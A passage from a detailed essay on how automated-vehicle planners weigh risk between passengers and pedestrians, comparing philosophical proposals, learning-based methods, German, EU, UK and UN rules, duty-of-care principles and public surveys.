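Geisslinger and colleagues' planner includes a discount for responsibility, although their simulations could not test it. The philosopher Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, gives the fullest argument for such a discount. In his main example, three men racing each other home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where someone is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks steering onto the footpath would be wrong, even though it would endanger one person instead of three.

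His reason is that the three men are liable to the harm. This means that they have lost their right not to bear the risk, not that they deserve to be hurt. People become liable in an accident if their action created the dangerous situation and three conditions hold:

- They were in a position to know that the action carried a real risk of creating such a situation.
- They could have done something else at a reasonable cost.
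- They acted voluntarily.

In a second example, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign off the closed route and jump over a barrier in front of a car. They caused the danger just as the partygoers did, but they could not have known they were doing so, so they keep their rights. Kauppinen also excuses people who run into the road to flee a terrorist attack, since staying where they were would have been too dangerous.

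These examples are difficult for a planner because its cameras would record much the same thing in each. A car can detect that the light was red and that someone stepped out, but usually not an attacker round the corner or a misleading sign two streets away. Kauppinen thinks people are good at judging responsibility from subtle cues, and present and near-future cars can't do it in real time. He concludes that this is one reason to restrict automated driving where cars mix with many pedestrians and human drivers, but he would balance it against the injuries that automation prevents.

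His comparison probably overstates how well human drivers would do. In his example, it is already too late to brake when the truck driver works out from the men's appearance and the time of year that they are coming from a party. A real driver would have about a second and would mostly be reacting. Humans may therefore have little advantage over cars during a crash, even if they are far better at judging responsibility afterwards.

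A designer could instead scale the discount by the probability that the pedestrian is responsible, so that the car need not be certain. If the full discount is 0.5, the car in the worked case brakes when that probability is above about 64%, because 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. But this doesn't help the people the estimate gets wrong. If 90% of those who cross against a red light are careless and 10% have a good excuse, the average discount is 0.45, and the car brakes for all of them. Someone fleeing an attack then faces a risk of 0.30 because most others who cross on red are careless.

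*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) draws lessons from a crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and these also count against large discounts. One is that a car must still react reasonably when another road user started the mishap, and another is that even a very confident prediction of what a pedestrian intends can be a poor basis for accelerating. Discounting the pedestrian's risk by half still leaves a strong reason to brake, but if the discount were close to 100%, the few seconds lost by braking could outweigh the risk that remained.

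Kauppinen's principle applies to the passenger too. Anyone who chooses to ride in a self-driving car knows, or should know, that it might endanger somebody, and can usually travel another way. Kauppinen therefore thinks that even a careful user is slightly liable, and that by default the car should put more of the risk on its user than on an innocent outsider. Philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin hold that such a user has merely been unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck removes blame but not liability, since the user still made the choice that put someone at risk.

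If the designer discounts the passenger's risk by 0.3 and the pedestrian's by 0.5, braking scores 0.157, the swerve 0.150 and the partial swerve 0.161, so the car swerves again. A designer who discounts only the pedestrian's risk therefore assumes that choosing to use the car creates no liability. The simplest alternative is to treat everyone as innocent during the emergency and let a court divide the blame afterwards. Compensation can't undo an injury, but a court has witnesses and time to think, so it is much less likely than the car to mistake someone fleeing for someone reckless.

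### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, developed Ethical Valence Theory, a method that changes whom the car protects according to how badly each person might be hurt. Everyone in or near the car has a claim on its behaviour, and the claim is stronger the worse the person might be injured. Each person also has a valence, a rank for how socially acceptable it is to satisfy their claim. The valence affects how much weight the car gives the claim.

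They leave the criteria for valences open. Their example ranks young pedestrians first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. They based this order on surveys of whom people in Western countries would spare. They acknowledge that the German ethics commission's ban on using personal characteristics would rule out the age groups, but a designer could still distinguish pedestrians from passengers.

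A moral profile then decides between the claims. Evans and colleagues describe two:

- Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the car's passengers is not severe.
- Threshold egoism protects the car's passengers, as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence is not severe.

The severity of a collision is measured by how much it changes a person's speed. For most types of collision, the limit is the change that gives about a 10% chance of serious injury. The limit is 7.78 m/s for someone in a frontal crash and 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian. The car uses its moral profile only when every available action would harm its passengers, harm someone else or break a traffic rule. Otherwise it plans in the ordinary way.

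Evans and colleagues tested the profiles in two simulated emergencies. The self-driving car carries a child and two adults. It can hit a wall, a child on foot, or an oncoming car carrying a child and an older person. Each manoeuvre has an 80% or 90% chance of going as planned. If it fails, the car ends up on a neighbouring path.

| Speed of the self-driving car | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
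|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

At 54 km/h, hitting the wall would change the passengers' speed by 14.2 m/s. This is above the limit, so the altruistic profile stops protecting the child and minimises harm to the passengers. Hitting the child would also be severe, so the egoistic profile stops protecting the passengers. At 27 km/h, both changes in speed are below their limits, so the altruistic profile protects the child and the egoistic profile protects the passengers. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a car as "altruistic" even though it would drive into a child to protect its passengers in the most dangerous crashes.

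In the worked case, the profiles give the same results as the rankings with thresholds in the previous section. If the pedestrian has the higher valence, and "severe" means a risk above 0.10, risk-averse altruism allows only braking, because the other two manoeuvres put the passenger above that limit. A planner that ranks the passenger first with a threshold of 0.10 also brakes. Threshold egoism makes the car swerve, as does ranking the pedestrian first. The theory mainly adds to such a ranking an account of who has which claim.

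The choice reverses between 27 and 54 km/h because of the limits. Simply adding up the expected harm in Evans and colleagues' figures gives the same choice at both speeds. Hitting the wall does the least total harm if each vehicle counts once, and hitting the child does the least if everyone inside the vehicles counts separately.

Evans and colleagues reject adding up claims across people, as a utilitarian would, because they want the car to answer to each individual. Yet their rule for comparing groups still depends on numbers, since it favours the group with more high-ranking members. They present the theory as a "what if" study for regulators, not as a recommended setting. The simulations assume perfect information about everyone's position, and the two examples only illustrate how the profiles work.

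### Triggers in more recent methods

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) have the system reconsider its decision when a score falls too low. They return to the car stuck behind a cyclist, this time on a road where overtaking is illegal. The system scores every trajectory from 0 to 1 on how well it satisfies the driver, the cyclist and a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, with a separate score for each. If the weighted sum of these scores drops below 0.7, the system generates and scores alternative trajectories.

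The weights stay fixed here, but the driver's and cyclist's scores fall by about 18% for every second the car keeps following after their patience runs out. If both run out of patience at the same moment and the policymaker remains fully satisfied, the average of the three momentary scores falls below 0.7 about three seconds later.

In the simulation, overtaking with a small gap scored highest under equal weights and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured a wide gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. The small gap won under equal weights even though close passes are what many cyclists fear most. A car that passes closely moves less far into the other lane, which satisfies the policymaker, and under the chosen formulas this compensates for the cyclist's discomfort.

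To stop designers from ignoring anyone, Suryana and colleagues multiply each trajectory's total score by a balance factor, which is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone has no weight. Because the factor depends only on the weights, it is the same for every trajectory. It can flag lopsided weights, but it can't change which trajectory scores best unless it is 0 and all trajectories tie. Suryana and colleagues leave open whether the weights should adapt to the situation.

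*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) changes the weights on driving rules to suit the situation. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The software loses reward for hitting something, leaving its lane or leaving the road, and each of these penalties normally has a weight of 1. When an obstacle blocks the lane, the weights on the lane and road rules fall to 0.1, while the weight on collisions stays at 1. The software can then learn to cross a solid line to get past the obstacle, which German law allows in this situation.

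The researchers built 1,000 such scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA and trained the agent on 800 of them. An agent with changing weights did better than one with fixed weights, though it still failed sometimes, most often by returning to its lane too early. The training software received a signal from the simulator when an obstacle was near, so the test didn't show whether a separate module could detect the trigger from sensor data. The scenarios also involved a conflict between progress and lane rules, which is much easier to settle than one between two people's safety.

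An agent trained with one set of weights for its goals normally has to be retrained if the designer wants different ones. Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids this by keeping a separate reward for each goal and giving the agent the weights as an input. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies this to a car that drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator, on routes with dense traffic and varied weather. During training, the software replays past experiences with different weights so the agent learns to drive well under many of them. The user's driving preferences set the weights, which can change during a trip.

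*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) extends this kind of training to lorries. It describes a method that searches for the weights at which the agent still has most room to improve and trains the agent on them. Such an agent could respond to context if another module set the weights, for example by raising the weight on pedestrians' safety near a school. The designer would still have to write or train that module, and its choice of weights would be the moral decision.

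*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching each set of priorities to a "value-aligned operational design domain". Each domain specifies which goals the car may sacrifice for which others, and the conditions for entering, remaining in and leaving the domain. When the car leaves one domain, it moves to another or hands the decision to a person.

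In one motorway example, the car may choose how to trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow. It can enter this domain only if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. If it becomes at least 85% confident that the journey will take over 20% longer than planned, it asks the driver what to do. If it becomes at least 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

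Rakow and colleagues did not run an experiment. Their proposal suits slow conflicts, such as whether to accept a delay, because there is time to ask somebody. In the worked case, nobody could answer before the crash. The proposal requires a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer arrives in time, so in an emergency, choosing the fallback would mean deciding whom to protect.

### Learning an order of reasons

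*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with Horty's prioritised default rules. The agent starts with no moral rules. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" tells it which duty it neglected and what fact gave rise to that duty. The agent adds this as a rule and ranks it above the rules it was following. Separate neural networks learn how to carry out each duty.

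Dargasz tested this in a small grid world where an agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. The agent has a duty to rescue anyone who falls in the water and a duty not to push anyone off the bridge. The judge, also a program, taught the agent to put rescue first. In 1,000 test runs, the agent rescued somebody in all 631 runs where a person fell in. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 runs, exactly those in which it detected a conflict between its duties.

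An agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards did better in the same world. It rescued people in all 874 runs where somebody fell in, and it never pushed anyone, because it had learned it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. Dargasz argues that this relied on a quirk of the simulation, since a real rescuer would not know how long the person could stay afloat. This is a fair criticism of the test, but waiting can also be right when the timing is uncertain.

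She then made drowning and pushing random. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step and a 50% chance that a collision would push someone in, the agent completed a rescue in 761 of 1,000 conflicts and pushed someone in 456. If the bridge would have cleared after one step, waiting would have prevented all 456 pushes but resulted in about 76 fewer rescues. This trade-off did not affect the agent's choices because its rules refer only to whether someone is in the water or on the bridge.

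A car trained the same way would have difficulty accounting for the river behind the wall, because "there is a passenger" and "there is a pedestrian in the way" are true whether or not the river is there. As with Horty's rules, somebody would have to add a rule about the passenger's risk and choose how much risk triggers it. Dargasz accepts that ignoring consequences and their probabilities is a serious limitation.

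### Small errors and sudden switches

One advantage of ignoring probabilities is that small differences in them don't change what the agent does. An agent that maximises expected reward might rescue the person in the water when the chance of drowning is 0.11 but wait when it is 0.10, although the difference hardly matters morally. Dargasz's agent behaves the same way in both cases. Suryana and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes in their method, where a slight change in the weights could produce a different overtaking manoeuvre.

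Some jumps are unavoidable because a car has to choose between distinct manoeuvres. Even if the weights change gradually, the car can still switch abruptly between braking and swerving. With a weighted sum, it switches only when two options have the same score, so a small error near that point has little effect on the total score the designer chose to optimise. The pedestrian's risk, however, may jump from 0.02 to 0.30.

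A limit on severity gives no such protection. Suppose the car in the worked case uses risk-averse altruism and "severe" means a risk above 0.20. If swerving gives the passenger a risk of 0.20, the car swerves and the two risks total 0.22. If the car wrongly estimates the passenger's risk at 0.21, it makes the partial swerve and the total becomes 0.27. The error of 0.01 therefore causes about five more serious injuries in 100 such emergencies than swerving would. Similarly, if Evans and colleagues' car is using the altruistic profile and estimates its impact with the wall at 28.1 km/h instead of 27.9, it can switch from hitting the wall to hitting the child.

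Errors also vary from one planning cycle to the next. If the estimated probability that the pedestrian is responsible moves between 60% and 68%, a full discount of 0.5 is reduced to between 0.30 and 0.34. The planner would alternate between swerving and braking several times a second, and the car might do neither properly.

Engineers commonly prevent this with hysteresis, which means that a system stays in its present state until conditions change by more than a set margin. The planner could keep its current manoeuvre unless another scores at least 0.02 better. In the worked case, it would then switch from swerving to braking only at a discount above 0.39, and back only below 0.25. Rakow and colleagues' motorway example has a similar gap, since the car needs 60 seconds to enter the domain but leaves it at 30.

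The drawback of hysteresis is that two cars in identical positions could act differently because they had different plans a moment earlier. That seems acceptable for a difference of 0.02, and much better than changing course repeatedly. But hysteresis only steadies the car's choice, so if the first estimate was wrong, it can keep the car on the wrong manoeuvre for longer.

### People who take advantage of the car

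Predictable priorities give people a reason to change their behaviour. If pedestrians learn that a self-driving car always stops for them, some will step out whenever they like, and passengers may wait a long time. Drivers could cut in front of the car for the same reason. Kauppinen notes that a responsibility discount could help, because people would have less incentive to avoid creating dangerous situations if everyone followed a moral code that ignored responsibility.

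As a deterrent, though, the discount is poorly targeted. In everyday traffic the car can usually stop gently, at almost no risk to the passenger, so it should stop even if it discounts the pedestrian's risk by half, and a pedestrian who exploits the car's caution loses nothing. The discount affects the outcome mainly in emergencies, where it makes a serious injury more likely. Small children and people who are drunk or fleeing danger won't take it into account. If the problem is delay, a horn, a fine or a roadside barrier would address it without injuring anybody.

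Priorities can also penalise people for being careful. Evans and colleagues repeat Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of them wearing a helmet. Hitting the helmeted rider does less harm, but it gives riders a reason not to wear helmets. Hitting the other rider looks like a punishment for breaking the law. Evans and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to ignore helmets when choosing, despite their clear effect on injuries. The planner would then sometimes choose the more harmful crash to avoid discouraging helmet use.

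### Checking priorities that change

If a car's priorities are fixed, an assessor can test one set of weights in many situations. If the car has five sets for different contexts, the assessor has five to test, along with 20 possible switches between them. A car that accepts any weights as input has too many combinations to test them all, and a neural network that drives well under two sets of weights may not drive well under a set halfway between them. A car can also use a good set of priorities in the wrong place, for instance if it mistakes a school street for an ordinary road.

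How easily an assessor can check a change of priority also depends on where the designer puts it. An assessor can read Dargasz's ranked reasons or the entry and exit conditions of Rakow and colleagues' domains directly. In Bogdoll and colleagues' system, the lower weights affect only the rewards during training. The finished network has learned when to cross the line, so an assessor has to infer from its driving what it treats as an exception.

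A defender of flexible priorities can reply that fixed ones are less simple in practice than they seem. In the worked case, the lorry changed the manoeuvre even though the weights stayed the same, so an assessor must still test a fixed formula in a huge range of situations. Fixed weights can also be consistently wrong, as when a car waits indefinitely behind a parked van because it is never allowed to cross a solid line.

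This reply is convincing for exceptions that are easy for the car to detect and do little harm if applied by mistake, such as crossing an empty lane to pass an obstacle. It is much weaker for giving less weight to people at fault, because fault is hard to detect and a mistake can raise the pedestrian's risk from 0.02 to 0.30. A cautious designer could therefore allow a few sets of priorities with published triggers, and give everyone full weight whenever the car is unsure which set applies.

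## Setting the weights and limits

Somebody has to choose the passenger's share of the weight, the thresholds and any discount for fault before a planner can run. With a weighted sum, the car in the worked case swerves if the passenger's share is below about 0.60 and brakes if it is higher. A designer therefore needs a good reason to set the share above or below that value, but doesn't need an exact figure. Some reasons come from regulations for self-driving cars, and others from the older law on careful driving and surveys of the public.

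### German and EU rules

Germany was one of the first countries to regulate these conflicts. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of its ethics commission, put human life above animals and property. It also ruled out any distinction by personal features, such as age or gender, when an accident is unavoidable. The DPMA, Germany's patent office, quotes the commission's warning that no technical system can replace a responsible driver's moral judgement about the effects of an accident.

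The commission's rules can support either the passenger or the pedestrian. They forbid people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who don't, which protects a bystander on the pavement from a car that swerves to save its passenger. But the commission also held that nobody has to sacrifice themselves for others, even when that is the only way to save them, and a passenger whose car is heading for a wall could cite that. The rules don't make clear whether someone who steps into the road is still a bystander. The members also disagreed about whether a car may reduce the number of victims when several people are already in danger.

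The German parliament put only part of this into the Road Traffic Act in 2021. The act requires the system to avoid and reduce harm and to give human life the highest priority. If every option would harm human life, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics. Parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims against each other and its sentence about uninvolved people, so the act has no rule for choosing between a passenger and a pedestrian.

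The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a decree from the German transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr), goes further by requiring the car to detect other road users, bystanders, animals and objects, weigh the risks to everything the law protects, and carry out a manoeuvre that fits the result. German law therefore requires a calculation much like the ones planners already make, but it does not set the weights. An annex adds that the car must not put its occupants' protection ahead of that of people outside it.

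The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) contain the same two prohibitions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left both prohibitions unchanged. It mainly added requirements for cars that park themselves, and lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for those cars. According to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026), other driverless vehicles could still get EU approval only in small series as of May 2026.

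None of these texts sets a weight, but the ban on subordinating people outside the car comes closest. On a strict reading, an injury to a pedestrian must count for at least as much as the same injury to a passenger, so the passenger's share can't be above 0.50. A car using a weighted sum would then swerve in the worked case. A looser reading forbids only a strict ranking with passengers first, so a share of 0.75 would be legal and the car would brake. The strict reading is more convincing, because a share of 0.75 makes one passenger's injury count as much as three pedestrians' injuries, and that seems to be what subordination means.

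On either reading, the clause works in only one direction, so it wouldn't stop a designer from giving the passenger a share of zero, although another clause requires the car to minimise risks to its occupants as well as to other road users. An assessor would also have to apply the first clause to thresholds because, as the rankings showed, a planner that nominally puts the pedestrian first will brake in the worked case if the pedestrian's threshold is 0.30.

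The ban on personal characteristics is hard to apply because, two clauses later, the EU rules also require manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account. Being on foot makes someone vulnerable but isn't a personal characteristic in the ordinary sense, so a separate injury curve for pedestrians should be allowed. Being 80 years old makes someone vulnerable and is also a personal characteristic. A planner that uses age to estimate injuries but gives everyone's risk the same weight arguably complies with the ban, yet a person's age can still determine whether the car swerves. Leaving age out, as Geisslinger and colleagues did, is legally safer but makes the estimates less accurate.

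A designer can also count vulnerability twice. The pedestrian's risk of 0.30 for braking already reflects the lack of bodywork and a seat belt. A designer who multiplies that risk by a further factor for "vulnerable road users" is making a moral claim about pedestrians rather than correcting the estimate, and needs to argue for it separately.

### Numbers in the regulations

The best-known figure in the EU rules is a suggested limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, which manufacturers may replace with another measure if they can justify it. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 3,000 hours a year would reach this limit with three deaths a year. The limit is the same whether the people killed are passengers or pedestrians.

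It would not settle the worked case either. Suppose such an emergency arises once in a million hours and one serious injury in ten is fatal. Always braking would then cause about 0.31 deaths per ten million hours and always swerving about 0.22, both well under the limit of one. Under a similar benchmark in the German decree for approving a car's operating area, the car must not endanger people considerably more than ordinary local traffic does. Limits like these can keep unsafe cars off the road, but they barely restrict how a safe car distributes its remaining risk.

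A vehicle with standing passengers should normally keep its combined braking and cornering to 2.4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a bus travelling at 30 km/h needs over 14 metres to stop, compared with about 5 at 7 metres per second squared. Under the regulation, a vehicle that is merging or turning shouldn't make other drivers brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, assuming they react within 1.5 seconds. These limits affect how discomfort and risk are shared, and a designer can copy them straight into the planner. But a vehicle may exceed the limit for standing passengers in an emergency, such as the earlier example in which protecting the 40 bus passengers conflicted with protecting the pedestrian.

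The European Commission's expert group took a different approach in its advisory report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). The group thought regulators might be unable to prescribe exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It said they should instead look at how the car distributes risk over all its driving, and whether this improves safety and makes it more equal between kinds of road user. It also recommended that cars adapt their driving around pedestrians and cyclists to protect them as well as other road users. This recommendation supports leaving a wide gap when passing a cyclist. How it applies to the worked case is less clear, because equal protection over a year of driving doesn't require equal risks in one emergency.

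### Britain and the United Nations

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads in Great Britain. The act does not cover how to weigh passengers against pedestrians, or whether personal characteristics should count. The careful and competent driver is a useful standard for following distances and speeds near schools, because such drivers mostly agree on them. It is less useful in the worked case, where two careful drivers could act differently and neither would have time to think.

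A UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was still pending in December. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, which have six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

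A companion global technical regulation is meant for countries outside that arrangement, such as the United States. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft, under which the car must not cause a collision and, if one is unavoidable, must aim to make it less severe. The draft has no numerical performance limits. "Less severe" does not settle the worked case, because braking makes the crash less severe for the passenger and swerving makes it less severe for the pedestrian.

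| Source | Status in December 2026 | Passengers against pedestrians | Personal characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | Advice | Protects uninvolved people, but no clear ranking | Forbids distinctions |
| German Road Traffic Act, 2021 | In force | Silent | Forbids weighting |
| German decree, 2022 | In force | People outside must not come second | Follows the act |
| EU approval rules, 2022 | In force | People outside must not come second | Forbid weighting |
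| EU expert group, 2020 | Advice | No ranking, but equal protection over time | Opposes discrimination in general terms |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | Law, with detail left to the safety principles | Silent | Silent |
| UN rules, 2026 | Regulation No. 185 pending | General duties on collisions don't rank people | General duties don't mention them |

### The duty-of-care answer

Some engineers think designers need much less new guidance than this, because traffic law already defines what drivers owe each other. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, regard US driving law as a social contract. In their view, a car behaves ethically if it meets its duty of care to each road user. It may not break its duty to one person to get a better result for another, or for society as a whole, so nobody has to compare the value of two people's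 lives.

Courts, however, accept necessity as a defence for breaking a traffic rule if the driver did so to prevent a greater harm and had no reasonable alternative. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, the danger must also be real and imminent, and the defendant must not have caused it intentionally. A Texas court has held that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed out of a cycle lane. California tells juries that ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking. The law therefore resolves many apparent conflicts without the need for a moral theory.

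To put this into a planner, D'Amato and colleagues define a zone around the car, the duty-of-care envelope. Its edge is the smallest acceptable distance to another road user or object, given the speed, the grip of the road and what others can reasonably be expected to do. When the car predicts a collision, it works through four options and takes the first that is available:

1. Avoid the collision, keep the required distance from everybody and obey the traffic code.
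2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but come closer than the required distance to the person or object that created the danger.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking the code, without coming too close to anybody else, and end up driving legally again or stopped safely.
4. Brake and steer as hard as possible to reduce the collision, still keeping the required distance from everybody else and ending in a safe state.

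Their main example closely resembles the worked case. A pedestrian steps out in front of a car on a road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line, goes round the pedestrian and returns to its lane. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian, because swerving would endanger somebody who had no part in the original conflict.

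In the worked case, by contrast, the swerve ends at a wall. It therefore fails the third option, which requires the car to finish by driving legally or stopping safely, and fails the fourth for the same reason. The partial swerve also fails because it ends at the traffic island, which leaves braking in lane. D'Amato and colleagues likewise conclude, in general terms, that a car facing one collision should not deliberately create another.

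This answer is clear, quick to compute and easy to explain in court, but about nine more people would be seriously injured per 100 such emergencies than if the car always swerved. D'Amato and colleagues accept that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome. But the car doesn't draw new people into a crash, and nobody has to fear that a car will choose to hit them as the lesser harm. This argument is strong when there is a cyclist in the other lane, but much weaker when there is only a wall.

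Any duty not to swerve into the wall is owed to the passenger, whom the swerve endangers, but the principles hardly mention passengers except when they discuss comfort and mobility. The passenger is safe in the worked case only because the planner may not end its manoeuvre in a crash. If the wall were a hedge and swerving gave the passenger a risk of 0.001, a planner that followed the rules literally would still brake and leave the pedestrian with a risk of 0.30. This is because the rules treat any collision as harm, however slight, and so forbid hitting the hedge just as they forbid hitting the wall.

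The necessity defence itself seems to allow more. Under Florida's instructions, the jury considers whether the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused. With equal weights, swerving in the worked case reduces the harm to the pedestrian by 0.28 and increases the harm to the passenger by 0.19, so a jury could well decide that the harm avoided is greater. D'Amato and colleagues replace this comparison with the simpler question of whether there is a collision. This removes the weights, but the law does not require the simplification.

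Their answer may also make the car harder to approve in Europe. They say that the planner doesn't put one group of road users ahead of another, and its code would contain no such priority. But in practice it protects the passenger whenever the only way to miss a pedestrian is to hit something solid. An assessor who checked only the software might approve the car under the EU rule on people outside it, but might not after considering who gets hurt.

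Somebody also still has to set several numbers, including how likely a collision must be before the car may cross a double yellow line and how large the envelope is. D'Amato and colleagues warn that with a very large envelope, an oncoming cyclist who would pass at a safe distance could stop the car from swerving. If two people step out together and the car can miss only one, both created the danger, so the duty to everybody else doesn't determine which one to miss. Everyday driving depends on what counts as an "unreasonable risk", which is the question the weights were originally meant to answer.

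US traffic law can fill some of these gaps, but slowly. Each state has its own code, few traffic cases reach an appeal court, and an appeal court's ruling binds only its own state. Some rulings are very exact, such as a Florida court's decision that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb justified a police stop. But no court has said how many seconds a car should delay its passenger to give a cyclist more room.

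### What surveys can and can't fill in

If the law leaves a range of weights open, a designer might ask the public which to use. The best-known attempt is *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), in which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 US participants in total. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people were much less keen to own such a car. In the last survey, with 393 participants, the median stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100, but only 21 if the law required the car to minimise deaths.

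The 76% result puts only a loose limit on the weights. Anyone who gives one passenger less weight than ten pedestrians should give the same answer, so the result fits any passenger's share up to about 0.91. In the second survey, 451 people considered different numbers of pedestrians. Average approval of sacrificing the passenger was 23% when it would save just one pedestrian. Taken at face value, this suggests that many people give the passenger a share above 0.50. Together, the two results leave a range from about 0.50 to 0.91, and the choice in the worked case changes from swerving to braking within that range.

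Even the lower end of this range is doubtful. Someone who refuses to sacrifice one passenger for one pedestrian may think passengers matter more, or may dislike making the car swerve into anyone when the total number of deaths is the same. A weighted sum has no term for this dislike of swerving. To measure the weight, a designer would have to vary both the numbers and which person the car hits if it does nothing.

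The Moral Machine, an online game, collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players chose between two fatal outcomes that differed in factors such as the number of people, their ages, and whether they were inside the car or crossing the road. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported that players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for pedestrians over passengers, the one most relevant to this conflict, was among the weakest. German and EU law forbid using age, so a planner in Europe cannot apply the preference for sparing the young.

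Critics have objected to both the sample and the questions. The players were volunteers and did not form a representative sample of any country. D'Amato and colleagues point out that US players tended to let elderly people, obese people and people with criminal records die, and they therefore doubt that crowdsourced answers are ethical. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option of a car that treats everyone equally, and most people chose it over preferences based on traits such as age and gender. The original game had no such option, so players who thought age irrelevant still had to choose who died, and their choices went into the data.

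Players of the Moral Machine also know the outcome of each choice for certain, which is unrealistic. In *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Krügel and Uhl avoid this by describing the choice in terms of risk. They surveyed a representative sample of people in Germany, using interactive pictures of ordinary traffic. Participants chose how the car should drive, and so how it shared the risk among the people on the road. They didn't simply keep the chance of a collision as low as possible. This task is much closer to what a planner does than the Moral Machine is, but the choices still had no consequences for the participants, as none of them was in the car.

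Survey answers also have to be combined into a single weight. Geisslinger averaged the answers to his online survey, but averaging can go against what most respondents want. Suppose 60% of respondents want the passenger's share to be 0.40 and 40% want 0.95. The average is 0.62, so the car brakes in the worked case, although most respondents chose a weight that makes it swerve. The median is 0.40, which matches the majority's choice but ignores how strongly the minority feels. A regulator would have to decide whether that matters.

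### Makers, owners and the public

Car makers have mostly avoided announcing a weight because doing so can provoke an outcry, as it did for Mercedes-Benz. In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at the company, told *Car and Driver* that if one person can be saved with certainty, the car should save that person, and that this meant the person in the car. After the outcry, the parent company, Daimler, said that the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. The clause in the German decree about people outside the car has since been nicknamed the "Mercedes rule".

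Von Hugo's reasoning, as the magazine reported it, was more about certainty than loyalty to customers, since sacrificing the passenger might not save anyone else. That is a fair point when the consequences of a crash are unknown, but it doesn't hold once the planner has risk estimates. In the worked case, neither person is certain to be safe whatever the car does. Daimler's correction doesn't settle the matter either, because a planner with no explicit weights still divides the risk between the two people, and its makers are responsible for how it does so.

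In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor propose letting the user decide, with a dial that runs from full altruism through impartiality to full egoism. The dial would in effect set the passenger's share of the weight. They argue for this partly because the law often excuses people who harm someone else to save their own lives, while a manufacturer who makes that choice for them in advance can't easily claim the same excuse. They add that a more egoistic setting could increase the owner's liability and insurance premium.

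If all owners choose the setting that best protects them, everyone is less safe than if all cars were impartial. Suppose people are passengers as often as they are pedestrians in emergencies like the worked case. If every car is impartial and swerves, a person's average risk per emergency is 0.11. If every car is egoistic and brakes, it is 0.155. Yet whatever others do, an owner who switches to egoism cuts their own risk as a passenger from 0.20 to 0.01. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller used this kind of argument, a prisoner's dilemma, to defend a mandatory setting. Insurance premiums could in principle correct the incentive, but they would have to be high enough to make people give up protection in their own car, and richer owners could more easily afford egoism.

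If the strict reading of the EU clause is right, owners could turn such a dial only from impartial towards altruistic. A few might do so. Before putting a child in the back seat, parents might also wonder whether another family member had turned it.

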